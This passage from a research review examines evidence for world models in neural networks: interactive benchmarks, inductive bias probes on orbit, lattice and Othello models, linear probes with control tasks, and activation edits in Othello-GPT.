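People and models also explored differently. People reset every world at least once, while Claude never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, and the models did this much less. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use resets to test their hypotheses, though they note that their data cannot establish this. They also saw models keep using a rule from the exploration phase after the test had contradicted it. A model that explores and responds to evidence in these ways would learn a poor world model even if it could represent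 a good one.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, also requires players to learn unknown rules by acting. The games come without instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and how to win. When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it reported that people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

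These scores are strong evidence that current models can work out how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions, at least well enough to win. They also make it likely that the AutumnBench results from 2025 are out of date. But ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a player does in the game. Unlike AutumnBench, it does not test whether the player can tell what lies behind a hidden region or when a rule changed. A model could therefore get a perfect score without fully learning the parts of the game that did not matter for winning.

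The same model scored 70.3 percent with one software setup and 100 percent with an adapted one, so a low score may reflect the setup rather than the model's limits. The perfect score may also overstate the model's own ability to remember the state if, for example, the adapted setup helped it keep track of earlier turns.

### Changes that should not matter

A model that switches its answer after every announced change would pass the room revaluations, so a good test also needs changes that should not affect the answer. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included such placebos in a test based on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about competing civilizations. Eleven models read reports from a game and forecast quantities such as a civilization's wealth. They then read about an edit to the game, such as extra money in a treasury, and forecast again. The researchers ran the game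 from the same saved point with the edit, without it, and with a placebo edit that should have almost no effect.

One of their measures, capture, compares the predicted effects with the real ones:

capture = 1 − Σ|predicted effect − real effect| / Σ|real effect|

Capture is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast of no effect. If an edit adds 10 units and the model predicts 25, capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the main setting, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by predicting no change. Most of them got the direction of the effects right more often than chance. However, they revised their forecasts as much after placebo edits as after real ones, which suggests they were partly reacting to the mention of a change.

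Li and colleagues estimate that even complete knowledge of the game's rules and current state would give a capture of only 0.39, because the game is partly random. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13 when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. The poor results therefore seem to be partly due to the models not knowing this particular game. The researchers had also modified Freeciv so that the civilizations' personality traits had more effect, so knowledge of the ordinary game could have misled the models.

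*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, navigates grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model receives the whole grid as text and moves one step at a time toward a goal. The researchers first rotated and mirrored the grids and swapped the start and goal, none of which changes the length of the best route. These changes had no statistically significant effect, so the agent was not relying on a particular layout. The study also used a useless object as a control.

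The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the goal, the agent fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up on 17 percent of trips, and 75 percent of its inefficient moves took it toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The agent took that route 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal on 71.4 percent of trips, compared with 75.5 percent on matching grids without a key.

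The matching grids differ only in the key, so the researchers can measure its influence. They suspect that the model has learned from games that keys are worth collecting. If so, the agent may have known where everything was but misjudged what it needed. An observer who saw only the wasted moves might mistakenly conclude that its map of the grid was wrong.

The same study used probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 82.5 percent of the agent's moves were optimal for the reconstructed grid, and 58 percent of its mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. The researchers infer that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map. But the probes rarely recovered walls, and a move into a wall can look correct on a map that omits the wall. For some of these mistakes, the model may have represented a wall that the probes failed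 to detect.

### Misread prompts, remembered puzzles and written code

The comprehension checks of Wu and colleagues show that misread instructions cannot explain most of GPT-4's failures, but the checks are less informative for weaker models. Claude 1.3 passed only 47.5 percent of the checks for base 9, so its near-zero accuracy at addition in that base could mean that it did not understand the rule. A check can also require some of the skill it is meant to separate from comprehension. In the Python task, the model had to work out the output of a short program to show that it understood the altered indexing.

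The format of a prompt can put a model at a disadvantage. In AutumnBench, people watched an animated colored grid, while the models read each frame as lists of color names, with 256 names for a typical grid. Warrier and colleagues found that the models' scores depended on the prompt's wording, although people scored well above them with every wording tested. They recommend that future tests report results for several wordings.

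A model may also need to write out its reasoning before it answers. In a version of the card game SET with one altered rule, GPT-4 found the right card 21 percent of the time when it answered directly and 61 percent when prompted to think step by step. The same instruction raised its score on the CogEval shortcuts from about half to perfect. But with the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 fell from 82.3 to 60.2 percent, and the older model davinci-003's score on the shortcuts fell from 0.49 to 0.09. Testing with a single prompt style can therefore underestimate a model's ability, and different models may need different prompt styles.

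A model may also succeed because the task was in its training data. To guard against this, Momennejad and colleagues wrote new prompts based on experiments that had used pictures or videos. They also pointed GPT-4 to a figure in one of the papers and asked it to explain the experiments and draw their maps, which it failed to do. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 hadn't been trained on the experiments, because a model could have learned from descriptions of an experiment without being able to reproduce a figure. The prompts have been online since 2023, so a rerun today would need new ones. Warrier and colleagues keep some AutumnBench problems private to avoid this kind of exposure.

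Changing the names or numbers in a problem prevents a model from repeating a memorized answer, but it leaves the problem's structure the same. For example, Qin and colleagues used random names, but placed them in ordinary family trees. Outsiders cannot check what most commercial models were trained on, but researchers who retrain a model on small new datasets at least know what those datasets contained.

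Many current systems can also write and run programs. One line of code converts a number from base 9, so a system with that tool could pass the arithmetic test even if the network itself adds only in base 10. In an unfamiliar game, a model could write a simulator, correct it whenever a prediction fails, and search it for a winning sequence of moves. The system as a whole would then have an explicit world model that a person could read and check line by line. Passing the test would show that the network can build such a model, but not that it keeps one in its activations. Repeating the test without code would help to distinguish these abilities, although a model that reasons in writing could still track the state in its notes.

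## Training on a few new examples to see what a model extrapolates

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a small new dataset, and the new examples are usually consistent with many ways of labeling other inputs. A model fine-tuned on ten labeled game boards, for example, still has to choose a label for an eleventh. Its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another is its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test for world models. If the new labels depend only on the state, a model that has learned the states should give the same label to any two histories that end in the same state, even if neither history was in the new dataset.

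This test is called an inductive bias probe, although it does not read the model's activations. Researchers make many small datasets, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and have every copy label the same new inputs. They then check which inputs receive matching labels across the datasets. They don't mark individual labels as right or wrong, because a small dataset can often be extended in several reasonable ways.

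### Two scores

Let φ(x) be the state that history x leads to, and let m_d(x) be the label, 0 or 1, that the model gives x after fine-tuning on dataset d. The two scores are

respecting state = P[m_d(x) = m_d(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

distinguishing state = 1 − P[m_d(x) = m_d(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

where the probabilities are over random datasets and random pairs of histories. The scores resemble compression and distinction, but they concern labels that the model has just learned instead of moves that it allows.

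In this example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right (R) or left (L). The histories "R" and "RRL" end at position 2, and "RR" and "RRRL" end at position 3. Each dataset gives every position one of two labels at random, so there are four equally likely ways to label positions 2 and 3. The table shows what four learners might predict for "R", "RRL", "RR" and "RRRL", in that order.

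| Learner | Labels 0, 0 | Labels 0, 1 | Labels 1, 0 | Labels 1, 1 | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uses only the last move | 0000 | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ignores the history | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses | random | random | random | random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner that uses only the last move gives "R" and "RRL" the same label in two of the four datasets, and likewise "RR" and "RRRL", so it scores 0.5 on respecting state. Of the four pairs that end at different positions, two always get the same label because they share a last move, and the other two get the same label half the time. The average match rate is 0.75, so the distinguishing score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

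Even the learner that tracks the position gets only 0.5 for distinguishing, because two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore report rescaled scores, on which a perfect model gets 1 and an uninformative one gets 0. Random guessing also gets the best possible distinguishing score, so a high distinguishing score means little unless the model also scores well on respecting state.

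### An oracle for continuous states

Two planets are almost never in exactly the same state, so the general version of the test works by degrees. For two inputs, it measures how well the model's predictions for one can be turned into its predictions for the other:

I(x, x′) = − min_h E_d[loss(h(m_d(x)), m_d(x′))]

Here h is a function from a permitted set that converts one prediction into the other. The orbit experiment uses the simplest choice, which leaves the prediction unchanged. With a squared loss, I is then minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. If three fine-tuned copies predict 1, 4 and 2 for one orbit and 1, 5 and 2 for another, I is −1/3.

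The researchers also compute I for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state and fits each dataset with an "admissible" function, such as a linear one. The oracle's value shows how large I should be for a given pair of inputs. They then group pairs by the oracle's value and average the model's value within each group. If the model extrapolates from the same state in the same way as the oracle, its average matches the oracle's value in every group.

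The result depends on which functions the researcher chooses as admissible. A model could track the state perfectly and still tend to fit curved functions where the oracle fits straight lines.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that predicts orbits had also learned such a law.

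They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin. Its predictions for unfamiliar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A high R² is easier to reach here because planets move little between observations, but the model also beat a rule that assumes no movement. The rule's squared error was about 6,000 times the model's one step ahead and about 1,000 times the model's 100 steps ahead.

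The researchers then made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each labeled with a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the model often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers next fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarize its predictions. Five samples, which they call galaxies, produced five different wrong formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which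 doesn't depend on distance. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to an oracle that received the true state and predicted from the two most similar training examples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each "galaxy" was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, so the model had no way to tell one from another. A formula search can return very different answers when the predictions are erratic, so the five formulas are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the model had five laws.

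The oracle also had an advantage over the transformer, which could not work out a planet's mass from the positions because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on that mass. The researchers partly made up for this by including two force values from every test trajectory in the training data. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which visibly move. It did no better, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r). Missing information about the masses therefore does not seem to explain the failure.

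A smaller version of the experiment tested three language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force magnitude at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were inaccurate. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well recognize the pattern.

### Lattices and Othello

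The other experiments used the two-score version. In the lattice task, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. The researchers trained a transformer, a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2 on random walks and on Othello games. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, and the two Mamba models are newer designs that also update a running memory at each step. The models' top predictions were always legal in the five-position lattice and more than 99 percent of the time in Othello.

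Both scores were high on the smallest lattices and fell as the number of positions grew. The next table compares pretrained networks with untrained ones of the same design that received only the fine-tuning. Each cell shows the untrained score, then the pretrained one. The last column is for a separate task, learning to classify whether an Othello board has more black or white disks.

| Architecture | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing | Disk majority, accuracy |
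|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

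On the lattice, pretraining raised every network's score for respecting state, though no network scored close to 1 on either measure except the LSTM on distinguishing. The transformer did worst. On Othello, pretraining raised the score for respecting state in four of the five architectures but lowered the distinguishing score in all five. The untrained RNN's 0.99 is what random guessing would produce.

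The Othello scores come from a narrow set of positions. In ordinary games, two histories that reach the same board nearly always have the same moves in a different order, so a model could pass by checking which moves had occurred. To block this shortcut, the researchers chose one common board after ten moves and used the 210 legal orderings that lead to it, along with the shorter sequences that begin those orderings.

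Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on two more questions about the board: whether black has more disks in the top or bottom half, and whether it has more along the edges. Pretraining improved accuracy on all three questions in every architecture. They combined their two scores into the ratio respecting / (1 − distinguishing) and reported "unsigned" correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy. They concluded that models with better scores transfer better to new tasks.

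Recomputing the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes as reported but a negative sign, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy across the ten networks. The untrained RNN accounts for much of this, because its near-random answers gave it by far the highest ratio. But the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks, at −0.6 to −0.7. Respecting state alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8 across the ten networks.

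The problem is clearest in the transformer. Pretraining made it slightly worse at Othello according to the two scores, but raised its accuracy on the majority question from 75 to 96 percent. The model had evidently learned something useful about the board that the scores didn't measure.

The random labels may be the reason. Two boards that differ by one disk can get opposite random labels, but they usually have the same answer to the majority question. A network with a good representation of the board might treat similar boards alike, which would help it count disks but lower its distinguishing score. This does not explain the low scores for respecting state, because two histories that lead to the same board should get the same label however the network compares different boards.

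Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 also raised the Othello transformer's distinguishing score from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its score for respecting state from 0.86 to 0.58. The transformer gave most inputs the same label when it had few examples, but as the number grew, it more often gave different labels to move sequences that led to the same board. This suggests that it was learning about individual move sequences.

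*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) provides stronger evidence that representing the state helps with later learning. It compares 41 Rubik's cube-solving networks that received different amounts of world-model pretraining. On the standard 3×3×3 cube, how accurately probes read the cube's state from the network's activations correlated at 0.96 with the share of cubes solved after fine-tuning, and at 0.98 with the share solved after further reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining could have improved the networks in other ways, so the correlation alone does not show that the state representation caused the gains.

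### Grouping states by their legal moves

The models' extrapolations might follow something coarser than the state. Vafa and colleagues suggest that models group together states with the same legal next moves. They calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of different states that have the same legal next moves and pairs that don't. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others, and the RNN scored 0.52 and 0.80. Every architecture scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both tasks.

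They also fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba model to write out the whole Othello board. It made many mistakes, but the legal moves on its incorrect boards often matched those on the real ones. The model seemed to recover just enough of the board to work out the next move.

Next-move training makes this plausible, because each prediction depends only on which moves are legal now. Other facts about the board affect later predictions, but a transformer can use the full list of moves each time. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* similarly argues that standard training gives a transformer no inherent incentive to compress its history into a compact state.

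The evidence also fits the simpler explanation that models confuse similar states. In the five-position lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves, and pairs of them are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for all other pairs. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably have more disks in common too. Comparing equally similar pairs with and without the same legal moves would separate the two explanations. The board reconstructions need a similar control, because changing a few disks at random would sometimes leave the legal moves the same.

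### Damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the network that the researcher wants to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this is why the orbit model appeared to know nothing about gravity. They repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear activation probe, which leaves the network's weights alone. These are the results on 50 test sets that differed from the training data:

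| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the pretrained network's activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The deeper layers changed most after full fine-tuning, and their units tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely. Information about mass was unaffected. Internò and colleagues attribute the loss of speed and distance information partly to narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. Identical masses can't explain the five wrong formulas if the original experiment sampled its stars as described, with masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

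Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested four networks that had all failed to predict a simulated supernova accurately. A linear probe on their activations predicted the explosion's internal energy with a correlation of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 because the network learned the new task from the fine-tuning data. Untrained baselines like those for the lattice and Othello help detect this.

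The high probe score does not overturn the original finding, though. The linear probe was trained on 10,000 trajectories, so its score does not show that the model would infer the right forces from a few examples. An average error of 24.5 percent is also too large for a precise law. And a model can contain a quantity without using it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) read a pendulum's energy almost perfectly from a network trained to predict the pendulum's next state, but replacing that value with one from another state barely changed the prediction. Energy may be a special case, since a network can predict the next state from position and velocity without computing energy.

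The disagreement is partly over what to measure. If fine-tuning erases what a network had learned about distance, the network did contain that knowledge, as Internò and colleagues say. But someone who fine-tunes it in the same way for a new physics problem will still get bad answers, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to test.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer had not learned Newton's law and look for the cause in how it was trained. They start with the 7,000 coordinate bins, which are unrelated symbols to an untrained transformer, so it has to learn which ones are close together. In the original model, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from the internal representation of its bin had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurry clusters, which made it hard to calculate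 distances, let alone forces. In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of their positions.

They then trained new transformers with three changes:

- **Continuous coordinates.** The model received and predicted positions as numbers, so it did not have to learn which positions were close together.
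- **Noisy histories.** Small errors in predicted positions build up and can send a planet into the sun. Adding random noise to past positions during training taught the model to cope with them. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data size tested.
- **A short context.** They limited some models to the two most recent positions, which are enough to estimate velocity and so to apply Newton's laws.

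How well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse depended on the context length. With two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. With 100 positions, it was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues describe the short-context model as Newtonian and the long-context model as Keplerian. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

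The original result therefore does not show that transformers cannot represent gravitational force. But the new task was easier, with one planet, one time interval and a star of fixed gravitational strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues also used activation probes rather than fine-tuning their models on small datasets, so it is not known whether the Newtonian model would extrapolate correctly from a few force values.

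It is also unclear whether the Keplerian model should count as a failure. An ellipse, the planet's place on it and the strength of the star's pull together determine the whole future orbit, so they describe the same state as Newton's variables. The two-score test would treat both descriptions alike, because it depends only on whether two inputs share a state. But the orbit version used linear functions of Newton's variables, so it could give a low score to a model that tracked the state as an ellipse.

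A fairer test of whether a model has learned the law would change the physics after fine-tuning. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) fine-tunes planetary transformers on 25 force values per orbit, then changes a physical parameter and tests the predicted forces without refitting. A model that had only fitted a curve to the familiar forces should then predict the wrong forces, whichever variables it used to describe the orbit.

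## Reading and editing internal activations

In the dispute over planetary orbits, a linear probe predicted gravitational force fairly well from the activations of a network that had extrapolated badly after fine-tuning. The strength of such evidence depends on how the researchers trained the probe and what they compared it with. A network may also contain information it never uses, so researchers edit the activations and check whether its behavior changes as expected.

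### How a probe works

To test whether a game model keeps track of the board, a researcher can run the trained model on thousands of games and save its activations at one layer after every move. A simple program computes the true board after each move. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the contents of a square from the activations, without changing the model itself, and scores it on held-out examples. The researcher trains a separate classifier for each square at each layer.

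A linear probe gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations and W contains the weights the probe learns. A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer, so it can detect combinations of activations that no weighted sum can.

A probe can score well even if the network hasn't computed the property being probed. If 53 percent of squares are empty on average, a probe that always predicts "empty" is right 53 percent of the time. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so researchers also train probes on an untrained copy and check whether probes on the trained network do better. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from activations that merely preserve the input.

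Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this last effect. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels. A word keeps its label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

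| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its advantage on the real task may come from its own capacity to memorize. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

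*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one fixed label, so the best possible model of the task simply memorizes each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which also reflects how hard the information is to extract.

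### How an intervention works

To find out whether the game model uses the board that a probe reads, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Give the model a history and record its activations and its predicted next moves.
2. Choose a change to the board, such as turning one white disk black, and compute which moves would then be legal.
3. Alter the activations until the probe reports the changed board.
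4. Let the model finish its computation from the altered activations.
5. Compare its new predictions with the moves that are legal on the changed board.

If the model's predictions after the edit match those expected for the altered board, the later layers respond to the altered information as they would to a real change on the board. Researchers can also copy activations from one input into the processing of another, or delete the information and see whether performance drops.

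A common way to delete information from a network's activations h is to remove the direction w that a linear probe found, replacing h with h − (h·w)w, where w has length 1. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place. If a network stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deletion leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. In small networks that tracked simple states, new probes trained after such deletions were as accurate as the original ones. In a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, deleting one direction reduced the network's accuracy by almost a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth without error. A large drop in the network's accuracy after deletion, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't show whether the network needs the information.

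Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe does better than chance, and to compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the full deletion reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. A copy of the information that only a nonlinear probe could read might still remain. Edits can also wrongly suggest that the network uses a representation, because they may change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

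### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the two Othello models that later received very different scores for compression and distinction. Both are eight-layer transformers called Othello-GPT and were trained only on the squares where players placed their disks. The model trained on championship games had an illegal move as its top prediction 5.17 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

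To check for memorization, the researchers trained another model on random games that excluded one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent. Some of the same boards could have appeared in its training games through other orders of moves, but the model could not have memorized the missing sequences.

The researchers then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer for each kind of probe:

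| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe barely outperformed the linear one on the untrained network, so its success on the trained networks is unlikely to come from its own computing power. It also made more than five times as many errors on the championship model as on the other trained model. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang would be difficult to build here because most mid-game boards, unlike words, do not recur. Even a powerful probe would fail to predict random labels for new boards, and so would look selective.

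To edit the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They edited the activations for the latest move at a middle layer and again at every later layer. One edit would probably not have been enough, because later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflected the original board.

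The test set had 1,000 boards that legal play could produce and 1,000 that it could not. If the edited board had N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the model's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Without the edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same boards. The unreachable boards are better evidence because no training game could have contained them, so the later layers could not have been relying on a memorized position.

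The researchers also edited one square at a time to see which squares influenced a predicted move. In the model trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned strategy as well as rules.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify disks by color. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model trained on random games records whether a disk belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.0 percent for a linear probe for black, white and empty.

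Let m be 1 if a disk is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disk is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe can read m directly but cannot get the color from m and t. A probe would score about 75 percent if it recognized the empty squares and guessed the color of every disk.

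This simpler encoding also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disk by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disk, with 0.02 errors on average. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher described the state differently from how the network encodes it.

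The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the leading predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the complete board. This remained true when the probe had to read only 90 percent of the squares correctly, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in that phase, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, which suggests that the network uses both shortcuts and the board representation.

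Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' representations to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy without labeled examples, so the finding does not depend on one network.

### A board built from local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, traced some of the steps the network uses to turn a list of moves into a board. When the latest move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron responds by pushing the representations of B4, C4 and D4 toward belonging to the player who just moved. This rule applies only to that part of the board, and it is sometimes wrong because B4 or C4 may belong to the other player. When it is wrong, later layers take longer to reach the right answer.

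The network also seems to work out legal moves from the board piecemeal. There are 1,036 arrangements of disks that can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, neurons that each respond to arrangements for a single move detected 75.2 percent of them almost perfectly. Switching off one such neuron in the middle layers typically lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percent, which suggests that many neurons contribute to each prediction. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed. The report's best guess is that the network uses a large collection of independent rules, although it does not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them.

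This is evidence against the idea that the network learned the rule for flipping disks once and applies it everywhere. It is much weaker evidence against a world model, because the local rules still produce a representation of the board, and editing that representation changes the predicted moves accordingly, even for boards that cannot occur in a game. Rules that map familiar move sequences directly to predictions would be more direct evidence against a world model, and the late-game shortcuts may include some of these.

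A reader's reply published with *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* adds that any fast parallel computation can look like a set of heuristics. A circuit that adds two numbers in a few steps consists of many small logical checks, none of which looks like addition. If a short description could generate the list of checks, the list might still be an algorithm. Another reply points out that the obvious method of updating the board after each move would take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. The network also cannot reuse the finished board from an earlier move, because that board becomes available too late in the computation.

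*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, describes its candidate rules with a single template: in a given direction, a certain number of one player's disks lie before a square that belongs to the other player. The template makes the rules seem easy to describe briefly, but the researcher supplied it, and the network could have learned only some instances of it. If the network learned each case separately, it should fail on rare arrangements that its rules do not cover. The compression score of 0.98 suggests that such failures are uncommon in random games, but searching for positions that make the network fail would be a better test.

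### Criteria for a world model

Three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT later proposed a general definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, divide a network into two stages. The first turns the input x into activations z, and the second turns z into the output y. For Othello-GPT, x is the list of moves and y is the prediction. Let M be a simplified description of the world, such as the contents of the 64 squares. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g recovers the true description from them:

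g(z) = φ(w)

where w is the actual situation and φ(w) is its description in M. Both functions must come from a set of simple ones that the researcher chooses in advance. Otherwise, g could be complicated enough to compute the board itself. The choice of M and g matters, since Othello-GPT fails with a linear g if M records black and white, but passes if M records mine and yours.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

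- **Learned.** No equally simple function can recover M from the input. Which squares are occupied in Othello fails this test, because a linear function of the move list gives the answer. The researchers also warn that word statistics already contain a rough linear map of some facts about the world, so finding geography in a language model's activations doesn't show that the network computed it.
- **Emergent.** No equally simple function can recover M from the output. A network trained to judge whether a review is positive must represent that judgment, so finding it inside the network is no surprise.
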